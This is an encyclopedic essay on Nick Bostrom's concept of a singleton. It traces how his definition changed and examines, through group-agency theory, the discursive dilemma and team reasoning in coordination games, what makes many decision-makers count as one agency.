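# What makes a world order a singleton: the "single decision-making agency" criterion and its borderline cases

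## Bostrom's definition and the tests it contains

In the study of humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note by Bostrom that a philosophy journal printed in 2006, is the fullest statement of the idea. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He uses the concept to ask whether intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely than not.

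Bostrom's examples of a "single decision-making agency" include a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human mind, also qualifies if nothing else can threaten it or thwart its plans. A human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to the same degree would qualify too if it came to dominate the world.

Bostrom also counts a world as a singleton if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures independently come to accept basically the same values. He treats those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency. Another example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by the code and can check who else does, joining benefits even those who don't care about the code itself, so it may spread to everyone. If the code also prescribes enough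 to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts this as a singleton too.

A dictator, a republic, a population that happens to agree, and a moral code have no obvious feature in common. A dictator gives orders, while a republic has elections and a legislature. The population that happens to agree has nobody in charge and nothing that obviously makes decisions, and a moral code is not a person or a group.

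### How the wording changed

Bostrom used the word for years before settling on a definition. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) said he was still looking for a good definition and offered some hints instead. He wrote that a singleton does not imply unity of mind and could contain many independent minds. It has "more to do with global efficiency". The economist Robin Hanson had described a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. Bostrom said such a future could not be a singleton, because it would be wasteful for the world as a whole. The concept did not require that efficiency to serve any particular goal. The global goal could itself be to let everyone pursue their own goals without coercion.

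Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) defines a singleton as a world order with "only one independent decision-making power" at the highest level of organisation. The essay is about whether competition might breed out everything that people value, and why only a singleton could prevent it. Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001, and Michael Wilson's *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) quotes Bostrom's announcement of the finished essay on 1 October 2004. The version on Bostrom's website cites works from as late as 2009, so some of its wording may date from after 2004.

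Near the end of the essay, Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be a monolith", except in what he calls the trivial sense that it must have some mechanism or decision procedure that enables it to solve its internal coordination problems. This requirement is not obviously trivial, because a singleton needs a way to settle questions when they come up, not just an absence of quarrels at the top. He then gives as examples a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely diffused moral code that provides for its own stability and enforcement.

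In the 2005 note, which Bostrom describes as a write-up of informal remarks from 2002, he replaces "independent decision-making power" with "decision-making agency". He now lists two powers a singleton would have and names one "essential property" of all possible singletons, the ability to solve global coordination problems. He also adds the population with converged values to his examples, drops the stable alliance, and omits the sentence about a decision procedure. It is impossible to tell whether Bostrom connected these changes, but they fit together, since a population that merely agrees has no evident procedure for deciding anything.

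The third wording comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The single agency is now "at the global level", and the definition no longer includes the two powers. Bostrom's examples are a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, a strong set of global norms that can enforce themselves, and an alien overlord, but no longer the converged population. What makes any of these a singleton, he writes, is "simply that it is some form of agency" able to solve all major global coordination problems. His 2005 wording did not include "all" or "major".

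| Year | Text | What stands at the top | What else Bostrom attributes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | *The Future of Human Evolution* | One independent decision-making power | A decision procedure for internal coordination problems; no external competitors |
| 2005 | *What is a Singleton?* | A single decision-making agency | Power to prevent threats and to control its domain; ability to solve global coordination problems |
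| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | A single decision-making agency | Ability to solve all major global coordination problems |

### The two powers

In 2005 Bostrom listed two powers of a singleton that later writers have relied on. The first is the ability to "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy", such as a rebellion within its borders or a rival beyond them. The second is the ability to "exert effective control over major features of its domain", and Bostrom names taxation and territorial allocation as examples of these features.

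Both are abilities, which a singleton may leave unused. Bostrom imagines a machine that only guarantees security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. In an endnote to *Superintelligence* he goes further and describes a singleton that does nothing except ensure that others respect certain treaty rules or libertarian principles. Such an order, which could tax but doesn't, would be "more akin to an extra law of nature than to a yelling despot".

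The list fits some of the examples much better than others. It is easy to say who sets the taxes in a dictatorship or a republic. In a world of converged values, we have to assume that people would agree on what each should contribute and then contribute it, and whether that counts as a power of taxation depends on how loosely we use the term.

### World governments and multipolar worlds

Bostrom calls a world government only one type of singleton among many, though readers tend to treat the two terms as synonyms. The moral code and the converged population have no government in the ordinary sense, and the discreet machine might not look like a government.

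Bostrom also writes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach of Earth. His remark that world government is a type of singleton therefore holds only where there are no such colonies or civilisations. Several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

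The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, which has two or more independent agencies at the highest level. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mostly uses "multipolar" for a future society with several competing superintelligent agencies. The broader sense also covers the present, and he notes in passing that humanity is not currently a singleton.

A world is multipolar if it has more than one independent agency at the top, however varied its inhabitants are. A singleton could contain an enormous number of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A singleton could also form without conquest, and the existing powers might remain in place. Bostrom thinks a multipolar world could become a singleton almost at once if its powers negotiated a treaty that resolved all the important global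 coordination problems.

### What a global coordination problem is

Much of the definition depends on coordination problems. The standard example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the prisoner's dilemma. Bostrom's case of two nuclear rivals, each of which would be better off if both gave up their bombs, can be treated as one. Each rival, A or B, either disarms (cooperates) or secretly keeps its bombs (defects). The numbers below show how good each result is for each rival, with A's number first.

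| | B disarms | B keeps its bombs |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A keeps its bombs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A gets 3 by disarming and 5 by keeping its bombs. If B keeps its bombs, A gets 0 by disarming and 1 by keeping its own. A therefore does better by keeping its bombs whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both reason correctly, keep their bombs and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had disarmed.

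A promise alone does not help, because each side would still gain by breaking it. Bostrom attributes the problem to mutual fear of cheating, but the payoffs make it slightly worse. Even a rival certain of the other's honesty would be tempted to cheat, since cheating would earn it 5 instead of 3.

In a global coordination problem, actors who each pursue their own interest produce a worldwide result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. The number of actors can be very large. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines a million people who all want minds capable of enjoyment to exist in the distant future. Each sees that one person's contribution would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else. Such minds then disappear, although everyone would have preferred to pay into a common fund.

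Economists and game theorists often use "coordination" more narrowly, for cases in which nobody has a reason to cheat. For example, drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but it hardly matters which, and no driver gains by breaking the convention once it exists. In such cases, an announcement may be enough to coordinate people. Bostrom's usage includes these cases, but his own examples are mostly conflicts of interest. In 2005 he listed dangerous arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality and evolution towards a dystopia. In 2014 he mentioned wars, military spending, overfishing, trade barriers and air pollution.

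Some of his cases mix the two kinds. For example, two people could make a deal worth a dollar in total, but each feels entitled to sixty cents and refuses to take less, so the deal falls through even though both want an agreement.

Extreme inequality fits least well on the 2005 list. Bostrom has in mind a state, an elite or a single person who gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to seize resources from everyone else. Once the winner is known, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the winner does not prefer any of the alternatives. Before the race, it is roughly one, since each contender might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. Bostrom comments that a singleton created in advance could have led to a fairer distribution, which suggests that he is considering the problem as it stands before the race.

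### Four tests

Bostrom's texts contain at least four answers to the question of what makes a top agency single, and each yields a test for world orders.

- The shared-goals test: the world has one top agency if all its powerful actors pursue the same ends. It comes from Bostrom's remark in 2005 that common values and those who embrace them would be an agency "in the broad sense intended here".
- The enforcement test: the world has one top agency if some body or arrangement can make every actor comply with its rules. The clearest source is the example in *Superintelligence* of global norms with "effective provisions for their own enforcement", and the power of effective control over a domain points the same way.
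- The no-rivals test: the world has one top agency if no other actor within reach can threaten that agency or block its plans. This is the power to prevent threats, and also the proviso that Bostrom attached in 2005 to the superintelligent machine.
- The coordination test: the world has one top agency if it can solve all major global coordination problems. Here the source is what Bostrom in 2014 called a singleton's "defining characteristic".

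Readers of Bostrom have understood "singleton" in different ways. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on the book, a participant called diegocaleiro held that the word was originally intended to mean an ability to stop evolutionary selection. On that view, a singleton could have this ability and be powerless in everything else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that he was not sure what such a limited singleton would mean. Another participant, Sebastian Hagen, took the word to mean an entity that has attained ultimate power in society and keeps it.

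A test is necessary if every singleton passes it, and sufficient if every world order that passes it is a singleton. Having four sides, for example, is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since many four-sided figures are not squares. One clear singleton that fails a test shows that the test is not necessary, and one world order that passes it but is clearly not a singleton shows that it is not sufficient. Each of the four sentences above uses "if", so it gives a sufficient condition but leaves open whether that condition is also necessary. Two tests might also be sufficient together when neither is alone, or there might be several ways of being a singleton, with no one test that every singleton passes.

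Bostrom's phrasing doesn't settle whether a singleton must have both powers. "Among its powers would be" can mean that every singleton has them or that a typical one does. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, uses the stricter reading. It includes both powers in the definition, while Bostrom lists them in a separate sentence.

In 2005 Bostrom described the ability to solve coordination problems as an essential property of all singletons. That makes it a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, since other things might share it. In 2014 he wrote that this ability "simply" defines singletons, which should make it sufficient as well. But the 2014 definition calls for "some form of agency" that can solve the problems, so a world order in which they happened to get solved would still have to contain an agency that solved them. The wiki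 of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also treats agency as the core of the idea, stating that humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to be a singleton.

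## When many decision-makers count as one agent

Bostrom uses "agency" in a broad sense, as he must if a moral code or a like-minded population is to qualify. But the sense can't be so broad that all the world's actors together count as an agency, with whatever results from their separate acts as its decisions. A sense that broad would exclude nothing. The world would have had a single agency at the top for as long as it has had people, and every arms race would have been one of that agency's decisions. Bostrom says that humanity is not currently a singleton, so some collections of decision-makers must fail to be an agency, and we need to know what they lack.

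### What an agent must be able to do

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has representations of how things are, aims for how things should be, and the capacity to process the two together so that it acts when the world doesn't match its aims. Their example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets any fallen cylinder upright.

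In a later restatement, Pettit explains that besides having an aim, the robot must register the details of each situation, and what it registers must keep shaping its behaviour as it pursues the aim. A machine that swept its arm across the same spot once a minute would sometimes right a cylinder by luck, but if we moved the cylinder a few inches, the machine would keep sweeping the empty spot.

List and Pettit ask for reasonable consistency rather than perfection. An agent's representations should respond to the facts, its attitudes should fit with one another, and its actions should fit its attitudes. People fall short on all of these and are still agents. But if something falls short nearly all the time, crediting it with beliefs and aims doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

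A system can meet these conditions without a brain, and even without having its representations in one place. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, gives the example of a naval vessel that no one person could manage and navigate alone. The crew can do it together, although the knowledge is spread among them. Such a crew is a group agent, a set of individuals organised so that the group itself has beliefs and aims and acts on them.

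A market is a harder case because it does something like representing and acting. Prices reflect shortages, and producers respond to prices. But Sandberg, who asks whether a market could have virtues, points out that its good results are only equilibria, in which each trader's choice is the best reply to everyone else's. There may be no reflection anywhere in the market on whether the overall result is good. The same is true of bad results. If a fleet is overfishing, each boat may be responding sensibly to the price of fish, and the market has no aim that the collapse of the stock would frustrate. On List and Pettit's account, a world run entirely by markets would have no agency at the top, however orderly it looked.

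### A council that contradicts itself

Voting can leave a group without a coherent view even when every member has one. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It could affect a world government too, though that seems a much easier case because its members meet, vote and issue orders.

Suppose a world council has three members, who vote on three claims: that a banned weapon is being built, that the council should intervene if one is being built, and that the council should intervene. Their votes are as follows.

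| | A banned weapon is being built | If so, we should intervene | We should intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. B believes that the weapon is being built but does not think it justifies intervention. C thinks such a weapon would justify intervention but does not believe that it is being built. Yet the council holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the weapon is being built, that it should intervene if the weapon is being built, and that it should not intervene.

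The problem first came up in the study of courts. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges decide whether to grant a retrial. Either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would require one. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore want a retrial, although a majority rejects each of the grounds for it. The appellant gets a retrial if the court votes on the outcome, but not if it votes on the grounds.

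Such cases need not be rare. There are four consistent ways to answer the council's three questions: those of A, B and C, and a fourth that denies the weapon exists but favours intervention anyway. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four, independently of the others, then all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations are equally likely. The majority contradicts itself only when one member holds A's position, one holds B's and one holds C's. This can happen in 6 ways, so the chance is 6/64, or about 9%. As the council grows, the chance rises towards 25%. Real opinions aren't random, and a council whose members think alike would contradict itself less often. But shared values aren't enough, since B and C might disagree with A only about the facts of whether the weapon exists and whether intervention would work.

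### Ways out of the dilemma

The council could vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow from them. It would then intervene, against the judgment of two of its three members. If it instead voted only on the conclusion, it would not intervene. That would be consistent too, but the council as a body would have no view about the weapon, so a later finding by inspectors that the weapon was real would not bear on any reason the council had given.

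List and Pettit also describe a procedure in which the members take provisional votes, check each result against the earlier ones, and decide which to give up if they conflict. This lets the group revise its view and is closer to how sensible committees work. But unless a member changes their mind, the council still can't follow the majority on every question. The majority's answers are yes, yes and no, and each of the four consistent positions differs from them on at least one. A's position overrules the majority on intervention, B's on whether the weapon would justify intervention, and C's on whether the weapon exists. The fourth position overrules it on two questions.

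A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. Suppose the council will intervene if and only if a weapon is being built, the weapon would work, and intervention could stop it. A doubts only that there is a weapon, B doubts only that the weapon would work, and C doubts only that intervention could stop it. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so if the council votes on the premises, it will intervene even though all three members think it shouldn't.

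List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that turn members' judgments on logically connected claims, such as the council's three, into group judgments, and showed that no procedure can meet four demands at once. First, it should work whatever consistent views the members hold. Second, its results should be complete and consistent. Third, it should treat all members alike. Fourth, the group's view on each claim should depend only on what the members think about that claim, in the same way for every claim. A dictatorship doesn't treat all members alike. Voting on the premises violates the fourth demand because it settles the conclusion differently from the premises. A council that acts only when unanimous never contradicts itself, but it fails the demand for completeness because in the case above it has no view on any of the three questions.

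*Group Agency* also concludes from results of this kind that some groups have minds of their own. Two councils with identical members could reach opposite decisions if one votes on premises and the other on conclusions. To work out what a council believes, we therefore need to know its procedure as well as its members' beliefs.

One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that members who know the procedure in advance can vote insincerely to get the outcome they want. If B knows that the council will vote on the premises, B can pretend to doubt that the weapon exists. The first premise then fails by two votes to one, and the council does not intervene, which is what B wanted. C could get the same result by voting insincerely on the other premise. To explain the council's decision, we would then have to look at what its members were trying to achieve, and talk of what "the council believed"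 could mislead us.

The other reason is that real groups may not work like voting formulas. *Accounting for groups*, a paper on how groups deliberate, argues that List and Pettit's demands neither describe group judgments in general nor set standards that such judgments have to meet. It uses data on how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments, and shows how each demand can fail for reasons easily explained by looking at the individual members. The board is about the closest example to a world council in the evidence, and it suggests that some apparent group minds are just people talking and adjusting to one another.

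These objections matter less for whether a world order is a singleton than for whether groups really have minds. A council that reached a consistent position by bargaining could still act on it, learn from the results and change course. Bostrom's concept requires a top agency with those abilities, but the agency doesn't have to be something over and above its members. There must also be some way to get from the members' conflicting judgments to a position that the group can act on.

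Over time, an agent has to treat some of its earlier decisions as binding or else withdraw them openly. Suppose the council announces in January that it will intervene against anyone who builds the weapon, finds in March that a country is building one, and votes afresh in April to do nothing. Each decision has a majority behind it, but after that no country could rely on the council's announcements or be deterred by them.

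### Looser kinds of unity

People can also act together without forming a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains how in *Shared Agency* (2014). Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, and that they do so partly because of the other's intention and through compatible plans. Their plans are not compatible if one is set on painting the whole house red and the other blue. When these intentions are common knowledge between them, Bratman says they have a shared intention. The painters can have different reasons, and sharing an intention does not create a third mind.

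Two great powers could share an intention to deflect an asteroid, and they might do it very well. But the intention would cover only that project. If a new virus appeared the next week, they would have to start negotiating a response. Either power could also stop intending to take part. A world with many successful joint projects could therefore still be multipolar.

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, describes a tighter bond. Her standard case is two people out for a walk together. If one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to object, which would make no sense if they just happened to be walking side by side. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment that they make together and neither can cancel alone. She calls people bound in this way a "plural subject". Sandberg uses her term and describes such people as jointly committing to an action or a belief under common knowledge.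 A committee could be jointly committed to a belief that some members privately doubt, which is one way for the council to have a single view about the weapon.

Sandberg holds that such a commitment need not rest on an explicit agreement. If it did, he says, human civilisation would presumably not qualify, since none of us chooses whether to take part. Without that requirement, it is easier for humanity to count as a plural subject, but the less people have to do to be committed, the less we can infer from their commitment about what they will do when they disagree. Countries that have signed a treaty are entitled to complain when one of them breaks it, but they may have no idea what to do next. Joint commitment gives a world order unity on the matters it covers, but the parties would have to commit themselves to a way of deciding new questions to have unity on those as well.

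Carol Rovane comes close to requiring this in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998). She argues that an agent extends as far as a commitment to overall rational unity, rather than as far as a body. This is a commitment to bring one's beliefs and preferences together, remove the contradictions, work out what follows, and act on the resulting judgment of what is best, all things considered. Several people who commit themselves to this for the sake of a common project can therefore form one agent, and a human being whose projects are never brought together in this way could contain more than one.

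On Rovane's view, the contradictory council becomes an agent when its members treat the contradiction as a problem they must solve together, from the council's point of view rather than from three separate ones. Continuing to vote is not enough. This standard is demanding, but it allows the members to remain separate agents outside council business. A world republic could therefore meet it on public questions while its citizens disagree about nearly everything else.

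Rovane's standard is not enough for a singleton, because a group can be committed to rational unity without achieving it. A council that sincerely tried to reach a common judgment and always failed would solve no coordination problems. Bostrom therefore needs both Rovane's commitment and List and Pettit's third condition, the capacity to act on what one believes and wants.

### Humanity as a coherent agent

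The EA Forum's wiki entry condenses these ideas, saying that humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to be a singleton. In support of this, Pablo, the editor who created the entry, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord on threats to humanity's future. The entry does not present the phrase as a quotation from either book, so it is safest to treat it as a paraphrase.

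Ord does write about humanity as an agent, but often for another purpose. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Sandberg quotes, Ord considers humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time". He asks whether humanity as a whole is patient or prudent, as we might ask about a person, and allows that this may only be a useful way of finding our weaknesses. An agent that includes the dead and the unborn can't hold a vote or respond to an emergency. This kind of agency can't distinguish one world order from another, because humanity has it under every world order.

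Ord (2020) writes in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* that "humanity is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But Ord adds that this is true of all collective agents, and that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that humanity currently lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" it needs to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover.

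If every collective agent is somewhat incoherent, the meaning of Pablo's sentence depends heavily on how much incoherence "roughly" allows. A government with feuding ministries may still be coherent enough to collect taxes and fight a war. Sandberg argues that humanity's institutions allow some reflection but have too little control over what humanity does, because the system of states is partly anarchic. He also lists arrangements that have sometimes achieved global change, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. He concludes that humanity's present capacity for autonomous agency is questionable but that it might become an autonomous agent later. If so, humanity could gradually come closer to being a singleton.

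"Behave" needs as much care as "roughly", because the coherent-agent reading is a good one only if it covers how humanity would behave in changed circumstances as well as how it has behaved so far. Suppose that two blocs, each with enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, keep the peace for fifty years. The world might seem to be steadily pursuing peace as an aim. But if one bloc built a reliable missile shield, it might attack, and nothing in the arrangement would work to restore the peace. In this respect, the two blocs resemble the machine that sweeps its arm over the same spot.

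### One actor or 330 million

A sceptic might reply that there is no fact of the matter, because anything can look like one agent or many depending on how closely we look. The objection comes up in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an EA Forum post about the dangers of very capable AI. Two of the commenters, Brian and Daniel, are probably Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster.

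The two were discussing whether one AI system would take over or several would share power. Brian expected several, and at first defined "multipolar" as a situation with agents whose values differ in non-trivial ways. He then noted that the United States, which we normally think of as a single actor, is highly multipolar by this definition because it consists of 330 million people with different values. A set of AIs with different values might likewise count as one actor if they coordinated on an overarching system of governance. Even one person has conflicting emotions and intuitions, and so could be "sort of multipolar".

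Daniel replied that the distinction matters because we worry about conflict and failures of cooperation, so we can define it by whether conflict is a significant possibility. Brian largely accepted this. He noted that his own definition left it unclear when a collection should count as one entity, and that we are more inclined to see many entities when serious conflict between them could well happen.

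The reply is appealing because we can usually predict what the United States will do abroad without expecting its citizens to start shooting at each other, even though they disagree about a great deal. It also handles a case Brian raised, in which a dictator's subordinates all hate him but each is afraid to move first because the others might report it. This regime contains many agents under Brian's original definition. Under Daniel's, it is one agent as long as a coup is unlikely, which makes sense because it may wage war and collect taxes quite efficiently.

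Civil war is a natural test of whether we should count agents by possible conflict. In 1859 the United States had one president, one Congress and one army, and it made treaties and raised revenue as a single state. But serious conflict between North and South was a significant possibility, and it broke out within two years. If we count agents by possible conflict, the country was already more than one agent in 1859, even though its government was still making decisions for the whole of it. Conversely, a country that seemed safe would count as one agent right up to a war that nobody had foreseen, unless we decided afterwards that we had counted wrongly. The number of agents would depend on how likely a war had to be and how far ahead we looked. Brian remarks that dictatorships tend to have coups or revolutions eventually, so over a long enough period hardly any of them would count as single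 agents.

The test can also lead us to count two agents as one. War between Norway and Sweden is not a serious possibility today, but they are still two agents, because each has its own parliament and they can adopt quite different policies on the same day. The test also requires us to have some idea of who the parties are before we ask whether conflict between them is possible. In the United States in 1859, they might have been the North and the South, slaveholders and abolitionists, or the separate states, and we can't tell which from the possibility of conflict alone.

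A better way to count agents is to look at how a group settles its disputes and whether its members act on the result. In December 1860, after Abraham Lincoln won the presidential election, South Carolina's convention voted to leave the Union. By the following February, seven states had voted to leave and the Confederacy had its own government. From then on, two governments made decisions that different populations acted on. The split happened when part of the country stopped accepting the results of the common procedure and set up another. War was already a danger by then, but the fighting did not start until April.

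This also answers most of the sceptic's worry. The United States is both one actor and 330 million, but these descriptions apply to different things, and Bostrom asks only about the highest level. Having many people doesn't count against the country's unity if a common procedure turns their disagreements into decisions. We also can't make a group into an agent just by describing it as a whole. However we describe the three council members, they will do one thing under one rule for resolving their contradiction and something else under another, and they may do nothing if they have no rule. Some cases will remain borderline because the procedure works only in part, as when half a country obeys its courts and the other half mostly ignores them.

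### What a decision procedure must do

Bostrom called it trivial that a singleton has some decision procedure for its internal coordination problems. This procedure must produce an answer when the members disagree. It must do so even on questions nobody foresaw, because the shared project of deflecting an asteroid did not help with a virus. Its answers must be consistent enough to act on, and when a new answer conflicts with an old one, there must be some way to give one of them up. The procedure must also respond to new information, which the sweeping machine did not do. Finally, the actors whose cooperation an answer requires must generally act on it, whether from fear, habit or conviction.

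The procedure doesn't need a single location, a leader to run it, or anyone's explicit agreement. It can leave most questions to individuals, as long as it can take up those that matter for the world as a whole. It also doesn't have to follow the majority, and the council's dilemma shows that it sometimes can't.

A world dictator who pays attention to the facts and whose orders people obey has such a procedure. So does a world republic if it can repair the contradictions that its votes produce, although who has the last word when its branches disagree is a separate question. A population with common values would also need a way to settle what those values require when its members disagree about the facts. Similarly, Bostrom's moral code would have to tell its followers how to settle their disagreements, or whose judgment to accept. If it told them only to favour one another, two followers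 who disagreed about whether to intervene against a banned weapon could both obey it perfectly and still have no way to decide.

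## Unity as shared goals

Among Bostrom's examples of a singleton, the population with converged values looks least like a decision-maker. Bostrom seems to require only that its cultures hold "fundamentally the same values or goals", and he doesn't mention any contact between them. The moral code, another of his examples, must also produce coordinated behaviour.

That makes it the purest case for the shared-goals test, under which the world has one top agency if all its powerful actors pursue the same ends. But two actors can have "the same ends" in several senses, and in one of them, having the same ends puts the actors in conflict.

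### The same words, the same state, the same ranking

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, recalls a pledge that King Francis I of France made to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both men wanted Milan, and they fought over it for much of the 1520s. Charles's army took Francis prisoner in 1525.

Kant tells the story to mock the idea that the desire for happiness could be a law for everyone because everyone has it. Each person wants their own happiness, so following this "law" would bring people into conflict. Francis and Charles shared a goal only in that the same words, "that I rule Milan", described what each wanted. "I" refers to a different man in each case, so no state of the world could have satisfied both. Their goals would have conflicted less if they had been less alike, for example if Francis had cared only about hunting.

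Many of the values we might expect to spread everywhere are of this kind. If every state puts its own security first, all states have converged on a value in the same sense as Francis and Charles, but the world can still be as multipolar as before.

Suppose instead that both men's first choice had been for Milan to keep its own duke. They would then have wanted the same state of the world, and might have been good allies while the duke lived. But if he died without an heir, as the last Sforza duke did in 1535, each man's second choice might be to have the city for himself. People can also agree on what they want but differ over how much they would give up for it, so a moral aim that everyone shares can go unfunded.

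To rule out these conflicts, the actors must rank all outcomes in the same way, using descriptions that don't contain "I" or "my country". They must also rank gambles in the same way. Suppose two governments agree that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, but the first values them at 10, 9 and 0 and the second at 10, 1 and 0. An even chance of X or Z is worth 5 to each, so the first government would rather have Y for certain and the second would rather gamble.

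This is a very strict standard, and Bostrom's "fundamentally the same" is probably looser. But the test is most likely to succeed under the strict version, so from here on, "sharing goals" means ranking everything, including gambles, the same way.

### Two plans and nothing to choose between them

Suppose that ten such agents can't communicate. They have two equally good plans, and they succeed only if all ten choose the same one. If each tosses a coin, the chance that they all choose the same plan is 1 in 512 (1 in 1,024 for each plan). So they will almost always fail, even though they all want the same things.

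Identical agents might not need to toss coins, since exact copies in exactly the same situation would reason the same way and pick the same plan. But that depends on how they think and what they see, as well as on what they value. If the copies tend to take the first plan on a list, and one of them has the list in reverse order, they will fail to coordinate.

Thinking alike is also a handicap when agents must do different things. If ten copies that reason identically must fill ten jobs, one each, they will all choose the same job. Choosing at random is better, but it fills all ten jobs only 10!/10¹⁰ of the time, or about once in 2,756 attempts. The odds are even worse for most world-scale projects, which involve far more than ten jobs.

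The matching game becomes much easier if the agents can see one another's first choices and try again, with everyone joining the larger side. They then succeed on the second attempt unless the first split them five against five, which happens about a quarter of the time. But "join the larger side" is a procedure for turning ten choices into one, and it works only if each agent can count on the others to follow it.

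### When one plan is clearly better

The game Hi-Lo lacks the tie that may make the matching game seem unfair. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a set of online course notes, gives a version by the economist Michael Bacharach in which you and another person each click A or B. If you both click A, you get £100 each. If you both click B, you get £1 each, and if you click different letters, you both get nothing.

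Gold and Sugden (2007) report in *Theories of Team Agency* that nearly everyone chooses the better option in experiments, but they point out that standard game theory can't recommend that choice. In that theory, a rational player does whatever pays best given what she expects the other player to do. If she thinks the other will click on A with probability *p*, A is worth £100 × *p* to her and B is worth £1 × (1 − *p*), so she should click on A if *p* is more than 1/101.

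She therefore needs to be only about 1% confident in the other player. But the assumption that both players are rational, and know it, doesn't justify even that much confidence. Each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If both were certain that the other would click on B, both would click on B, and neither could do better by switching alone.

The same problem can remain even when the players in a prisoner's dilemma are given a common goal. Suppose two nuclear rivals stop caring about their own results and each want only the highest average for the pair. The table shows that average for the disarmament game used earlier to explain coordination problems, and for an example from Gold and Sugden. In their example, if only one player defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect.

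| Average for the pair | Both disarm | Only one disarms | Neither disarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier disarmament game | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gold and Sugden's numbers | 8 | 5 | 6 |

In the earlier game, the common goal is enough to make both sides disarm. Disarming now gives 3 instead of 2.5 if the other side disarms, and 2.5 instead of 1 if it doesn't, so each side should disarm whatever it expects the other to do. With Gold and Sugden's numbers, one-sided disarmament is the worst result for the pair, perhaps because it invites a war. A side that expects the other to keep its bombs should then keep its own, so two powers that want only what is best for the pair could stay armed indefinitely.

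Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden independently proposed a solution called team reasoning, as Natalie Gold recounts in a handbook chapter. People can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Each person works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, that means clicking on A.

According to Gold and Sugden, this requires common knowledge that each member identifies with the group and wants the same thing for it, and that one combination of actions is better than all the others. The last condition fails in the matching game, and they leave open what a team should do there.

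Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people come to reason as a team. For Bacharach, it depends on whether a person happens to see the problem as "ours", much as one may see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. A team-minded player then has to consider the probability *w* that the other player is team-minded too. If players who aren't team-minded always defect, Gold and Sugden's numbers give the pair an average payoff of 8*w*² + 10*w*(1 − *w*) + 6(1 − *w*)² when team-minded players cooperate, compared with 6 when everyone defects. Cooperation is better only if *w* is more than one half.

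Sugden treats team reasoning as a commitment that takes effect only when one has reason to think others have made it too. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. Assurance that others have made the commitment could come from public promises or long experience of how people behave.

On either account, sharing a goal is different from being a team. Gold and Sugden distinguish a change in what agents want from a change in the unit of agency, meaning whose choice the reasoning is about. Bostrom's converged cultures have gone through the first change, but each might still be deciding what it should do given what the others will probably do. In that case, there are as many agencies as cultures.

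### The same goal and different information

Agents with a common goal may also know different things. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of this case in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. He places the theory midway between the study of individual decisions and game theory.

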